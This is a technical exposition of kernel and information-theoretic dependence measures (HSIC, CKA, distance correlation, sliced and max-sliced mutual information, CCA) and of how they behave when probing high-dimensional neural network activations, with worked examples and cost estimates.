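A kernel k(h, h′) is a function that measures the similarity of two vectors. The linear kernel is the inner product h·h′. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−|h − h′|²/(2σ²)), equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) comes from Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*. For n labelled inputs, let K_ij = k(h_i, h_j) and L_ij = l(y_i, y_j), where l is a kernel for the labels. Double-centring a matrix means subtracting the row mean and the column mean from each entry and adding back the overall mean. If K̃ and L̃ are the double-centred matrices,

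HSIC(K, L) = (1/(n−1)²) Σ_ij K̃_ij L̃_ij

This value changes with the scale of the kernels. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, use a normalised version, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which lies between 0 and 1:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) )

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" compared the activations of two networks on the same inputs, using the second network's activations in place of labels. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting weights, which earlier similarity indexes failed to do.

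Distance correlation, from Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2008), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, uses distances instead of similarities. Let A and B be the double-centred matrices of the distances |h_i − h_j| and |y_i − y_j|. Then

dCov²(H, Y) = (1/n²) Σ_ij A_ij B_ij

dCor²(H, Y) = dCov²(H, Y) / √( dCov²(H, H) · dCov²(Y, Y) )

Chakraborty and Zhang (2019) explain in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* that distance covariance is equivalent to HSIC with the kernel ½(|h − h₀| + |h′ − h₀| − |h − h′|), where h₀ is any fixed point. Double-centring removes the two terms that contain h₀ and leaves only the distance term.

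### Four points

The product example can be worked by hand with four activation vectors at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each labeled with the product of its coordinates.

With linear kernels, a corner has an inner product of 2 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −2 with the opposite corner. The corresponding products of the labels are 1, −1 and 1. Both kernel matrices are already centred, so HSIC is proportional to the sum of their entrywise products, which is 4·2 − 4·2 = 0.

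Distance covariance does better. Adjacent corners are 2 apart and opposite corners 2.83. The average distance in each row is 1.71 for the activations and 1 for the labels, which gives these centred values:

| Pair | Ordered pairs | A | B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A corner and itself | 4 | −1.71 | −1 | 6.83 |
| Adjacent corners | 8 | 0.29 | 1 | 2.34 |
| Opposite corners | 4 | 1.12 | −1 | −4.49 |

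The contributions add up to 4.69, so dCov² is 4.69/16 = 0.29, and dCor² is 0.28.

If the four corners are the whole population, each equally likely, these values are exact and show that H and Y are dependent. If the corners are only a sample of four inputs, the values are no evidence of dependence. Labelling the left corners −1 and the right corners +1 would give a dCov² of 0.71. The largest contribution in the table comes from the zero distance between each corner and itself.

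### What the kernel can detect

With linear kernels and a single-number label, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between Y and each coordinate of H. Kornblith and colleagues give the general form, the squared Frobenius norm of the cross-covariance matrix. For a balanced label coded as ±1, linear HSIC is a quarter of the squared distance between the two class means. A difference-of-means probe uses the difference between the same two means. In the running example, the means are four standard deviations apart, so linear HSIC is 4. Linear HSIC is zero whenever every covariance is zero, even if H and Y have a strong nonlinear dependence.

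Other kernels are also inner products, but of long lists of features computed from the vectors. For the Gaussian kernel, these features include products of coordinates, so a covariance between features and labels can reveal nonlinear dependence. A kernel is characteristic if the average of its features determines the whole distribution, as it does for the Gaussian kernel. If both kernels are characteristic, population HSIC is zero only when H and Y are independent. Population distance covariance is also zero only when they are independent.

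The signal can still be very small. On the four corners, let s = exp(−2/σ²) be the Gaussian kernel between adjacent corners. HSIC is proportional to (1 − s)² for the product labels and to (1 − s)(1 + s) for the left–right labels. Their ratio, (1 − s)/(1 + s), is 0.76 at σ = 1 and 0.01 at σ = 10. At a large bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel is almost as insensitive to the product as the linear kernel is.

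### Bias and cost

Székely and Rizzo showed that the sample distance correlation of two independent vectors tends to 1 as both dimensions grow and the sample size stays fixed. This happens because distinct activation vectors in high dimension are almost equally far apart, so the zeros on the diagonal of each distance matrix account for most of its variation, and both matrices have these zeros in the same places. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2019) use this result to motivate a corrected version of distance correlation in *Asymptotic Distributions of High-Dimensional Distance Correlation Inference*.

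CKA has the same bias. For two unrelated sets of activations on n inputs, whose d coordinates all have equal variance, linear CKA is about d/(d + n), or 0.80 at width 4,096 with 1,000 inputs. If the variance is uneven, the participation ratio replaces d. The bias is smaller for a binary label, where the uncorrected dCor² of independent variables tends to 1/√(n − 1), about 0.10 for 100 inputs.

The correction leaves out the diagonal and changes the centring to

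A*_ij = a_ij − (1/(n−2)) Σ_l a_il − (1/(n−2)) Σ_l a_lj + (1/((n−1)(n−2))) Σ_lm a_lm

where a_ij = |h_i − h_j|. The sum of A*_ij B*_ij over distinct pairs, divided by n(n − 3), is an unbiased estimate of dCov². It averages zero under independence and can be negative. For a sample consisting of the four corners, it is −1.10.

A permutation test computes the two matrices only once, since shuffling the labels reorders the rows and columns of one of them. Shuffling is sometimes unnecessary. Gao and colleagues prove that, under independence and some regularity conditions, the corrected dCor² times √(n(n − 1)/2) is approximately standard normal in high dimension. Only the total dimension of the two variables has to grow, so the result allows wide activations with a single-number label. With 1,000 inputs, a corrected dCor² above 0.0023 would be significant at the 5% level. The normal approximation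 can fail when one component dominates the variance of the activations, and a permutation test is then safer.

The amount of computation grows as the square of the sample size, as Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues state for their HSIC test in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*. A matrix for 10,000 inputs has 100 million entries and takes 0.8 gigabytes. For 100,000 inputs it takes 80 gigabytes. With linear kernels, the analyst can avoid the matrices by computing the covariances directly. For a Gaussian kernel, a common approximation replaces each vector with about a thousand random features of the form cos(ω·h + b), with ω drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation 1/σ, and computes their covariances with the label. Averaging HSIC over small blocks of inputs also saves time, but the result is noisier.

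### Why the measures become linear in high dimension

In the running example, activation vectors with the same label are 90.5 apart on average and vectors with different labels 90.6, with a standard deviation of about 1. Over such a narrow range, the distance is almost a linear function of the squared distance. If τ² is the mean squared distance,

|h − h′| ≈ τ/2 + |h − h′|²/(2τ)

The squared distance equals |h|² + |h′|² − 2h·h′. Double-centring removes every term that depends on only one of the two vectors, which leaves −h·h′/τ, the linear kernel up to sign and scale. The same argument applies to a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is close to the typical distance.

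Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension*, turn this into a theorem. For vectors H and Y with p and q coordinates, the unbiased sample distance covariance is

dCov_n²(H, Y) = (1/τ_HY) Σ_i Σ_j cov_n²(H_i, Y_j) + remainder

where cov_n² is an unbiased estimate of the squared covariance between two coordinates, and τ_HY is the product of the root-mean-square distances in H and in Y. The remainder becomes negligible under these conditions:

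- Every coordinate's variance is bounded away from zero, and its second moment is bounded above.
- Squared distances concentrate quickly around their mean, which requires the coordinates within each vector to be only weakly dependent.
- Both p and q go to infinity, while n stays fixed or grows more slowly.

HSIC with Gaussian or Laplacian kernels reduces to the same sum, up to a factor, even if the bandwidth is the median distance between samples.

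If each coordinate depends only on a fixed number of neighbours, the third condition requires n² to be much smaller than both p and q. At width 4,096, that means far fewer than 64 inputs. Gao and colleagues prove that distance correlation detects one kind of purely nonlinear dependence if p and q are equal and much smaller than √n, which at the same width means far more than 17 million inputs. Most probing datasets fall between these limits, where the theory is largely open.

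The loss of power can start at much lower dimensions. In one simulation, Zhu and colleagues generated 5,000 datasets of 60 samples each. H had independent normal coordinates and Y was made up of their squares, so every covariance between H and Y was zero. The table gives the share of datasets in which permutation tests at the 5% level detected the dependence.

| Measure | 5 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
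|---|---|---|
| Distance covariance | 99.4% | 34.6% |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel | 99.8% | 36.1% |
| HSIC, Laplacian kernel | 100% | 77.9% |
| Distance covariances summed over pairs of coordinates | 100% | 100% |

Their remedy, in the last row, adds up the distance covariances between each coordinate of H and each coordinate of Y. This works well if single coordinates depend on each other, but it misses the product example, in which neither coordinate alone is informative about the label. Chakraborty and Zhang divide the coordinates into groups and redefine the distance so that the measure captures nonlinear dependence between groups. Their measure can detect the product if both coordinates are in the same group. With 4,096 coordinates in random groups of 64, the chance of that is 1.5%.

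### A single label

The theorem does not cover the usual probing problem, because a label such as harmfulness has only one dimension and q cannot grow. For a balanced label coded as ±1, though, the distance covariance is a quarter of a well-studied quantity, the energy distance between the two classes:

dCov²(H, Y) = ¼ ( 2E|X − Z| − E|X − X′| − E|Z − Z′| )

Here X and X′ are independent activation vectors with one label, and Z and Z′ are independent vectors with the other. *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Zhu and Shao, 2019) shows that permutation tests based on this distance, or on its Gaussian and Laplacian counterparts, mainly detect differences in the coordinates' means and in their total variance. For a binary label, the measures can therefore detect a property that makes activations spread out more in all directions without moving their mean, which a linear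 probe would miss. They have almost no power to detect a property encoded in the product of two coordinates, because it changes neither the means nor the variances.

Suppose H has 4,096 independent coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and HSIC uses a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is the median distance, 90.5. To detect dependence with 80% probability at the 5% level, HSIC needs about 225 inputs if the label equals the first coordinate, but about 1.8 million if the label is the product of the first two.

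### Bandwidth and dominant coordinates

A smaller bandwidth makes the kernel less linear. In the same calculation, reducing σ from 90.5 to 7.1 lowers the number of inputs needed to detect the product from 1.8 million to about 18,000. The number needed to detect the single coordinate rises only from 225 to about 350. The best bandwidth depends on the form of the dependence, which the analyst does not know in advance. An analyst who tries several bandwidths has to repeat the search for each shuffle in the permutation test.

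Kornblith and colleagues set the Gaussian kernel's bandwidth to a fraction of the median distance. Gaussian and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, so they used linear CKA by default. The results may agree partly because the Gaussian kernel is nearly linear at such bandwidths. If so, the agreement is weak evidence that the networks' activations lack nonlinear structure.

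Directions with large variance also dominate these measures, even when they are unrelated to the label. In the running example, the linear CKA between H and Y is only 0.06, although the best guess of the label is right 97.7% of the time. If the activations varied in 20 directions instead of 4,096, the same shift between the means would give a CKA of 0.60. Adding one irrelevant coordinate with a standard deviation of 100 to the original 4,096 would reduce CKA to 0.0004, and linear HSIC would need more than 9,000 inputs to detect the dependence, instead of about 60.

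Some language models have a few coordinates of very large magnitude. Centring removes a large value that is the same for every input, but one that varies between inputs can hide variation in the other coordinates. Standardising each coordinate solves this problem if the large variation is confined to a few coordinates. It does not remove a dominant component spread over many coordinates, and it amplifies coordinates that hardly vary, which may contain only noise.

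### Distance covariance as an average over projections

The length of a vector is proportional to the average size of its projections onto random directions. If v is a random direction of length 1,

|h| = γ_d · E_v|v·h|,  γ_d = √π Γ((d+1)/2) / Γ(d/2)

where Γ is the gamma function. The factor γ_d is 1 for d = 1 and about 80 for d = 4,096. With the labels fixed, dCov² is a weighted sum of the distances between activation vectors, so the same average carries over:

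dCov²(H, Y) = γ_d · E_v[ dCov²(v·H, Y) ]

Distance covariance is an average over one-dimensional projections of the activations. When Y is a single number, the analyst can therefore approximate it with less computation by averaging over a limited number of random directions. Sorting the projected values reduces the number of operations for each direction from the order of n² to n ln n.

For any direction v, the population distance covariance is above zero if the projection v·H depends on Y. But at width 4,096, a random direction typically gives each coordinate a weight of about 1/64. In the running example, the label shifts a random projection by about 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 4 along u. In the product example embedded in 4,096 dimensions, a random projection is nearly independent of the label, because the product of the two relevant weights is about 1/4,096.

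## Measuring dependence on low-dimensional projections

Distance covariance is an average over random one-dimensional projections of the activations. An analyst can average mutual information (MI) over projections in the same way, and Goldfeld and Greenewald named this average sliced mutual information (SMI). Estimating MI from full activation vectors may take too many samples to be practical, but a projection reduces each vector to a single number, whose MI with a label can usually be estimated from a few thousand samples. Later work replaced the random projections with informative ones.

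### Sliced mutual information

Suppose that Y is a vector too, such as the activations of a second network. Then

SMI(H; Y) = E_{v,w}[ I(v·H; w·Y) ]

where v and w are independent random directions, each of length 1. If Y is a single number, its only directions are +1 and −1. Changing its sign leaves the MI unchanged, so only the activations need projecting:

SMI(H; Y) = E_v[ I(v·H; Y) ]

The same formula works for a categorical label. To estimate it from n labelled inputs:

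1. Draw d independent standard normal numbers and divide the resulting vector by its length. This gives a random direction v.
2. Compute v·h for all n activation vectors.
3. Estimate the MI between these n numbers and the labels, for example with bins or nearest neighbours.
4. Repeat for m directions and average the estimates.

When both variables are vectors, the analyst must draw v and w separately. Goldfeld and Greenewald give an example in which H has two independent standard normal coordinates, (h₁, h₂), and Y is (h₂, −h₁), which is H rotated by 90 degrees. H determines Y completely, but their projections onto the same direction are independent, whichever direction the analyst chooses.

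The table gives values in nats for the running example with d = 2 and for the product example.

| Example | MI | SMI | Most informative single projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, δ = 4 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Product of two coordinates | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

In the running example, a projection at an angle φ to u shifts by 4 cos φ standard deviations between the labels, so slices range from fully informative to useless. In the product example, the most informative direction is a diagonal. The product h₁h₂ is positive exactly when |h₁ + h₂| is larger than |h₁ − h₂|, and the two are independent, so a large |h₁ + h₂| makes a positive label likely. The MI along this direction is ln 2 − ½ = 0.193 nats, and the best guess of the label from it is right 75% of the time.

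### Properties

SMI is zero only if H and Y are independent. SMI is an average of non-negative terms, so if it is zero, practically all of the terms are zero, and the label doesn't change the distribution of any projection of H. The distributions of all the one-dimensional projections of a vector together determine the vector's distribution, so the label doesn't change the distribution of H either.

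SMI never exceeds MI, because projecting can lose information but can't add it. The gap between the two has no general limit, so Goldfeld and Greenewald warn against using SMI as a stand-in for MI, even though both are measured in nats. In the running example at its full width of 4,096, the SMI is about 0.0005 nats, because random directions rarely align closely with u.

Unlike MI, SMI can rise when someone processes the activations. Goldfeld and Greenewald show this with two independent standard normal coordinates and a property Y equal to the first. Suppose one multiplies the second coordinate, which is irrelevant to Y, by a positive factor a. Averaging the MI over all directions gives

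SMI = ln(1 + 1/a)

This is 0.69 nats at a = 1, 2.40 nats at a = 0.1 and 0.10 nats at a = 10. The MI is infinite throughout because the first coordinate determines Y exactly.

SMI thus depends on the relative scale of the coordinates. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number has no effect, but standardising each coordinate does. A single irrelevant coordinate of very large magnitude, like those in some language models, can dominate most random projections and hide the dependence. SMI values from two layers are comparable only if the analyst has scaled both layers the same way, and even then a difference may come from the irrelevant coordinates.

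### Estimation error

Goldfeld and Greenewald prove a bound for the procedure above:

E|estimate − SMI(H; Y)| ≤ M/(2√m) + δ(n)

Here M is an upper limit on the MI of any single slice, and δ(n) is the largest expected error of the one-dimensional MI estimator with n inputs.

The proof compares the estimate with the average of the true MI along the same m directions. That average differs from the SMI only because the directions are random. Each of its terms lies between 0 and M, so each has a variance of at most M²/4, and the standard deviation of the average is at most M/(2√m). The rest of the error is an average of m one-dimensional estimation errors, each no larger than δ(n) in expectation. For a balanced binary label, M is at most 0.693 nats, so with 1,000 directions M/(2√m) is below 0.011 nats.

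The width of the activations affects the bound only through M and δ(n), which both concern pairs of single numbers. Projecting a smooth density gives another smooth density, so for sufficiently smooth densities δ(n) shrinks like n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors, whatever the width. The width can still change the constant in front of this rate. Halving the error takes about four times as many inputs, compared with 2^D times as many for a typical estimator of the full MI in D dimensions.

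Drawing more directions does not reduce δ(n), because the estimates for all directions use the same inputs and estimator. With 10,000 inputs, ten bins and a binary label, each one-dimensional estimate is too high by about 0.00045 nats, and so is their average. In the running example at full width, this bias is about as large as the SMI. A permutation test accounts for this bias, because shuffling the labels leaves it nearly unchanged.

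Goldfeld and Greenewald also used SMI to test pairs of vectors for independence, with 1,000 random slices and five kinds of dependence. SMI did at least as well as MI estimated with the same nearest-neighbour method. Its advantage was large when the two vectors shared one or two underlying signals, but small when each coordinate of one vector was a noisy copy of the matching coordinate of the other, because a random pair of directions then carries far less information than the best pair.

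### Slices with several dimensions

A single number discards most of the structure in a vector. Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *k-Sliced Mutual Information*, project onto k dimensions at a time:

k-SMI(H; Y) = E_{A,B}[ I(AᵀH; BᵀY) ]

A and B are random matrices, each with k perpendicular columns of length 1. To draw A, the analyst fills a d × k matrix Λ with standard normal numbers and computes Λ(ΛᵀΛ)^(−1/2). Using a QR decomposition, a standard routine that turns the columns of a matrix into perpendicular unit vectors, is slightly faster. Drawing A takes time proportional to dk², which is negligible compared with the time needed to project the data. The formal definition requires k to be no larger than the dimension of either variable. For a single label, the natural version projects only H.

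k-SMI never falls as k grows, and it equals the MI once k reaches the full dimension of both variables. In the product example, k = 2 recovers all 0.693 nats. In the running example at full width, raising k from 1 to 10 increases the value from about 0.0005 to 0.005 nats.

For two vectors with d_H and d_Y dimensions, Goldfeld and colleagues prove that the error from using only m random projections is at most

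C · √( k(1/d_H + 1/d_Y) / m )

The constant C depends on the covariance of the data and on how sharply their joint density varies. It is about 21 for nearly independent standard normal coordinates. For two 4,096-dimensional vectors and 1,000 projections, this gives a bound of 0.015 nats for k = 1 and 0.046 nats for k = 10. The error shrinks as width grows because projections from a high-dimensional space resemble each other, but k-SMI itself typically shrinks too.

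This theorem assumes a joint density, so it doesn't apply to a binary label, but a direct calculation gives a similar result for the running example. The MI of a random slice is nearly proportional to the square of the slice's overlap with u, so the standard deviation of the MI across slices is about √2 times its mean. Averaging over 1,000 slices therefore estimates the mean with a standard error of about 4.5%.

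Larger values of k make each MI estimate harder. When a small neural network with ℓ hidden units estimates the MI of each slice, Goldfeld and colleagues bound the total error by a constant times

√k · ( 1/√m + 1/√ℓ + k/√n )

so the part that depends on sample size grows as k^(3/2). Their guarantee requires the log-density to have k + 3 bounded derivatives. The corresponding guarantee for full MI between two vectors of width 4,096 requires 4,099.

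The best k depends on how many signals the two variables share. In independence tests with vectors of 5 to 20 dimensions, k = 1 had a clear advantage when the vectors shared one signal, and k = 2 was generally best when they shared two. With three or four shared signals, k = 3 slightly outperformed k = 2 for larger samples. Any MI estimator can work on the slices, including the pretrained InfoAtlas of Hu and colleagues.

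k-SMI also has uses outside the study of activations. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* uses it to bound how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data, for networks trained within random low-dimensional subspaces of their weights.

### Canonical correlation analysis

If only a few directions carry the dependence, it makes sense to look for them. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the direction a in H and the direction b in Y whose projections a·H and b·Y have the highest correlation. With Σ_H and Σ_Y the covariance matrices and Σ_HY the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of H and those of Y, the solution comes from the singular value decomposition of

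T = Σ_H^(−1/2) Σ_HY Σ_Y^(−1/2)

The largest singular value is the highest attainable correlation. Multiplying the matching singular vectors by Σ_H^(−1/2) and Σ_Y^(−1/2) gives a and b. The next singular values correspond to further pairs of projections, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The problem can be solved exactly, in time that grows as the cube of the larger dimension.

For a single label, the CCA direction is proportional to Σ_H^(−1) cov(H, Y), the weights of a least-squares regression. If the label is binary, linear discriminant analysis finds the same direction. The canonical correlation is 0.89 in the running example. It is zero in the product example because CCA uses only covariances.

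### Max-sliced mutual information

Tsur, Goldfeld and Greenewald (2023), in *Max-Sliced Mutual Information*, keep the linear projections of CCA but choose them to maximise MI instead of correlation:

mSMI_k(H; Y) = max_{A,B} I(AᵀH; BᵀY)

The largest SMI that any linear transformation can produce equals the MI of the most informative pair of projections, which is mSMI with k = 1. In the example with an irrelevant second coordinate, shrinking that coordinate towards zero makes every slice reflect the informative one.

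Like SMI, mSMI is zero only under independence and never exceeds MI. It is at least as large as k-SMI for the same k, because a maximum cannot be below an average.

If H and Y are jointly normal, the best projections are those of CCA, and

mSMI_k(H; Y) = −½ Σ_{i=1}^{k} ln(1 − σ_i²)

where σ_1, σ_2 and so on are the singular values of T in descending order. The full MI has the same formula with the sum over all the singular values. If ten of them equal 0.5 and the rest are zero, the MI is 1.44 nats, but mSMI with k = 1 is only 0.14. *Curse of Slicing* (2025) points out that mSMI can even fall while MI rises, if the dependence becomes more evenly spread.

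For other distributions there is no formula, so Tsur and colleagues train the projections together with a neural critic like the one in MINE. The matrices A and B form the first layer of the network and reduce each pair to 2k numbers, which the critic scores. Training adjusts the critic and both matrices to increase the Donsker–Varadhan estimate, and a QR decomposition keeps the matrices' columns perpendicular and of length 1.

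The procedure yields an estimate and the projections that produced it. It resembles the method of Abdelaleem and colleagues but uses linear projections. Tsur and colleagues also allow nonlinear ones.

In one experiment, they split images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves, and found the k projections of each half that were most informative about the other. They then trained a classifier to recognise the digit from the projections of the top half. With k = 8, the classifier was right 67% of the time using mSMI and 55% using linear CCA. A version of CCA with neural networks in place of linear projections reached 65%. Nonlinear dependence between a few linear projections was evidently useful for this task.

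The choice of k can also matter when removing a property from a representation. Tsur and colleagues trained representations of census areas to predict child poverty while penalising mSMI between the representation and the share of women in each area. They measured the remaining dependence as the highest correlation that neural networks could find between functions of the representation and functions of that share. The correlation was 0.795 without the penalty. Penalising mSMI with k = 1 reduced it to 0.220, leaving dependence that larger projections could detect, and k = 6 reduced it to 0.026.

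### mSMI for a binary label

With a binary label there is nothing to project on the label's side, so mSMI with k = 1 is the largest value of I(a·H; Y) over all directions a. For a fixed direction,

I(a·H; Y) = S(Y) − min_g E[ −ln g(Y | a·H) ]

where g can be any function that turns the projected value into probabilities for the two labels. Choosing the best direction as well gives

mSMI_1(H; Y) = S(Y) − min_{a,g} E[ −ln g(Y | a·H) ]

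This is the usable information for a particular family of predictors, those that compute one weighted sum of the activations and then apply any function to it. Logistic regression belongs to the family, but its function always has the same S-shape. It follows that

linear usable information ≤ mSMI_1(H; Y) ≤ I(H; Y)

where the linear usable information is that of logistic regression. In the running example, the log-odds are themselves a weighted sum, so all three quantities equal 0.63 nats. In the product example they are 0, 0.19 and 0.69 nats.

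The free function adds information when the probability of the label does not rise or fall steadily along the projection. For example, if the label changes only the spread of a coordinate, a function that separates values near zero from extreme ones can capture that difference.

An analyst can therefore estimate mSMI with a probe made of a single linear unit followed by a small network. The usual lower bound from a probe's test loss then applies to mSMI as well as to MI. Comparing that loss with logistic regression's shows whether adding the small network helps. Using k linear units instead of one gives a bound on the corresponding k-dimensional quantity.

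### Overfitting the projection

Unlike a random direction, an optimised one is fitted to the data, and in high dimension this can greatly inflate the measured dependence. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 activation vectors of width 4,096 and labels each one by tossing a coin, so the true MI between activations and labels is zero. A least-squares regression of the labels on the activations still explains on average 4,096/9,999 = 41% of the labels' variance. On the same data, the fitted direction separates the labels with about 80% accuracy, and the MI along it appears to be about 0.26 nats.

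Maximising MI directly can only raise the value on the training data further. Tsur and colleagues prove that, if training finds the best network with ℓ hidden units, the error of their estimator is at most a constant times √k(1/√ℓ + k/√n). The width d does not appear in this rate, but the constant depends on the size of the region that contains the data. The length of a vector of standardised activations grows as √d, so the bound does not rule out severe overfitting at realistic sample sizes.

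As with any probe, the remedy is to choose the projection on one part of the data and estimate the MI along it on another. With 10,000 training inputs in the running example, the difference-of-means direction retains about 0.62 of the 0.63 nats on new inputs. For the coin-toss labels, the MI on new inputs is close to zero.

Goldfeld and Greenewald checked for overfitting when they optimised projections of paired images of handwritten zeros and ones. Both images in a pair showed the same digit, so they shared 1 bit of information. The optimised SMI was 0.680 bits, compared with 0.0752 for a random matrix. When they repeated the optimisation on pairs of unrelated images, the estimate was 0.0289 instead of zero. This overfitting was small, but the images had only 784 pixels, and the result does not carry over to activations with several thousand dimensions and a similar number of samples.

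### Optimised distributions of slices

Random slices include many uninformative ones, while mSMI ignores everything outside the best few directions. Fayad and Ibrahim (2023), in *On Slicing Optimality for Mutual Information*, take a middle course and optimise the distribution from which the directions come:

SMI*(H; Y) = max_σ E_{(v,w)~σ}[ I(v·H; w·Y) ]

The maximum is only over distributions σ whose directions are diverse. The average angle between the lines along two independent draws, v and v′, must be at least ω, and w must meet a similar condition. Without this constraint, σ would concentrate on the most informative pair of directions, and SMI* would equal mSMI with k = 1. If the constraint is loose enough for uniformly random directions to satisfy it, SMI* lies between SMI and mSMI with k = 1.

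In the running example's 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are on average about 89 degrees apart. Suppose ω is 45 degrees and every direction lies at 33 degrees to u but is otherwise random. Two such directions are typically about 45 degrees apart, so they just satisfy the constraint. Projecting onto any one of them keeps 84% of the full shift between the labels, which gives an MI of about 0.57 nats. SMI* is therefore at least that large, while uniform slicing gives 0.0005 nats.

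Fayad and Ibrahim train neural networks to turn uniformly random directions into informative ones, with a penalty when the directions are too similar. In a small example with two-dimensional vectors that share one coordinate, they placed most slices near that coordinate by hand and needed about 75% fewer slices to detect the dependence perfectly. As with mSMI, an analyst who learns the distribution from labelled activations should evaluate it on other data. The value also depends on ω, which has no natural setting for a given layer.

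### Cost for one layer

The table gives the approximate number of multiplications for one layer with 10,000 inputs, a width of 4,096 and a binary label. The trained methods make 200 passes over the data, and each critic has one hidden layer of 100 units. The counts exclude the small amount of computation needed to estimate MI in one dimension with bins, and they would be lower if the methods exploited symmetry.

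| Method | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 16 billion |
| mSMI with k = 1, projection and critic trained together | 20 billion |
| SMI, 1,000 directions, bins | 41 billion |
| k-SMI with k = 5, 1,000 projections, before estimating MI | 205 billion |
| CCA | 240 billion |
| Distance covariance | 410 billion |
| SMI, 1,000 directions, a separate critic for each | 3.6 trillion |

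Current hardware can handle any of these totals. The computation for average slicing grows in proportion to n, d and m, and most of it is a single matrix multiplication. It becomes slow only if the analyst trains a neural estimator for every slice. Tsur and colleagues found that each pass over the data took far longer with average slicing than with mSMI when both used neural estimators.

Significance tests change how the methods compare in computation. With average slicing, the analyst can store the projected values and repeat only the one-dimensional estimates after each shuffle of the labels. Retraining mSMI for 1,000 shuffles would take about 20 trillion multiplications. Fitting the projection and the readout once on the training data, then shuffling only the held-out labels, takes much less computation.

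### Layers and memorisation

In *Using Sliced Mutual Information to Study Memorization and Generalization* (2023), Wongso, Ghosh and Motani applied SMI to three image classifiers during training: a five-layer network trained on handwritten digits, a six-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs in ten classes, and VGG16, a larger convolutional network trained on photographs in 100 classes. They projected each layer's activations but not the class labels, and found that 1,000 directions and 10,000 images generally gave stable estimates.

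Before training, SMI with the labels was close to zero at every layer. After training, it generally rose with depth, and most of the increase from training came in the first five of 50 passes over the data. In the convolutional networks, SMI increased mainly in the deeper layers, and in the six-layer network it fell slightly in the early layers. As with Alain and Bengio's probes, the rise with depth reflects a change in how the activations represent the classes, not a gain in MI.

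Wongso and colleagues interpret SMI as average usable information and relate it to the margin between classes. Suppose the activations of two equally common classes lie in two spheres with a gap between them. Along some directions, the projections of the spheres do not overlap, so the projected activation determines the class. The SMI in bits is therefore at least the share of such directions. If the gap equals the sum of the two radii, that share is two thirds in two dimensions and one half in three, and a wider gap increases it. MI is 1 bit in all these cases because the full activations always determine the class.

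At a width of 4,096, the same gap gives a share of almost zero, so this bound is of little use unless the activations effectively occupy few dimensions. Wongso and colleagues also relate SMI to intrinsic dimension. This dependence on dimension complicates comparisons between layers too. Convolutional networks usually have longer activation vectors in their early layers, and a random slice of a longer vector tends to carry less information about the label even if the classes are equally well separated. The near-zero values before training show that layer size alone does not produce the rise with depth, but layer size may exaggerate it.

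Wongso and colleagues also trained networks on partly incorrect labels, which a network can fit only by memorising individual examples. SMI between the activations and the noisy labels decreased in all layers and stabilised sooner in earlier layers than in deeper ones. In other experiments, SMI at the second-to-last layer correlated with the gap between training and test accuracy. These correlations across trained networks do not establish that low SMI causes poor generalisation.

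Dentan and colleagues (2024) studied memorisation in language models fine-tuned for classification, using a version of SMI that gives a value for each training example. It averages

ln( p(v·h, y) / (p(v·h) p(y)) )

over random directions v for a single activation vector h and its label y. The value is negative if h looks more like the activations of other classes than those of its own. Dentan and colleagues use low values early in fine-tuning to predict which examples the model will later memorise.

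## What projection-based measures lose in high dimension

Sliced mutual information (SMI) is above zero whenever the activations H and the property Y are dependent. In a wide layer, however, it can be so small that this guarantee has little practical value. How small it gets depends on the form of the dependence.

### Dilution of a linear signal

Take a balanced label coded as ±1, and let m(t) be the average label among inputs whose projection v·H equals t. If m(t) stays close to zero, the label's remaining entropy at t is about ln 2 − m(t)²/2, so the mutual information (MI) of the slice is

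I(v·H; Y) ≈ ½ E[ m(v·H)² ]

In the running example, the label shifts the projection by s = δ(v·u) standard deviations, and m(t) is about st/2. The projection's variance is close to 1, so the slice carries about s²/8 nats of information about the label.

The remaining step is to average (v·u)² over random directions. Rotate the coordinates so that u lies along the first axis. Then (v·u)² is the square of the first coordinate of v. The d squared coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each averages 1/d, and

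SMI(H; Y) ≈ δ²/(8d)

At δ = 4 and d = 4,096, this is 0.00049 nats, even though a linear readout predicts the label with 97.7% accuracy and the label's MI with the activations is 0.63 nats.

Drawing many random directions does not produce one that keeps much of the information. *Curse of Slicing* shows that the squared overlap between a random direction and a fixed one in d dimensions follows a Beta(½, (d−1)/2) distribution. To keep a tenth of the 0.63 nats, a slice would need a squared overlap of about 0.034, which has a probability below 10⁻³⁰. The best of 1,000 random directions typically carries about 0.006 nats.

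With 10,000 inputs and ten bins, the upward bias of 0.00045 nats would make up nearly half of the estimated SMI. A permutation test accounts for this bias well, since the average over 1,000 directions varies by less than 2% between shuffles. By a rough calculation, about 400 inputs are enough to detect the dependence with 80% probability at the 5% level. Dilution therefore does not prevent detection here, but it makes the size of the estimate misleading, because the estimate can be near zero even when the label is almost perfectly decodable.

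When the noise is unequal across directions, the total variance of the activations replaces d, and the squared distance between the class means replaces δ². If the activations in the running example varied in only 20 directions, including u, the SMI would be about 0.08 nats. Dilution may therefore be weaker in real layers with a low effective dimension than their width suggests.

### A product of two coordinates

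In a full-width version of the product example, all 4,096 coordinates are independent standard normal variables, and the label is the sign of h₁h₂. The MI is still 0.693 nats.

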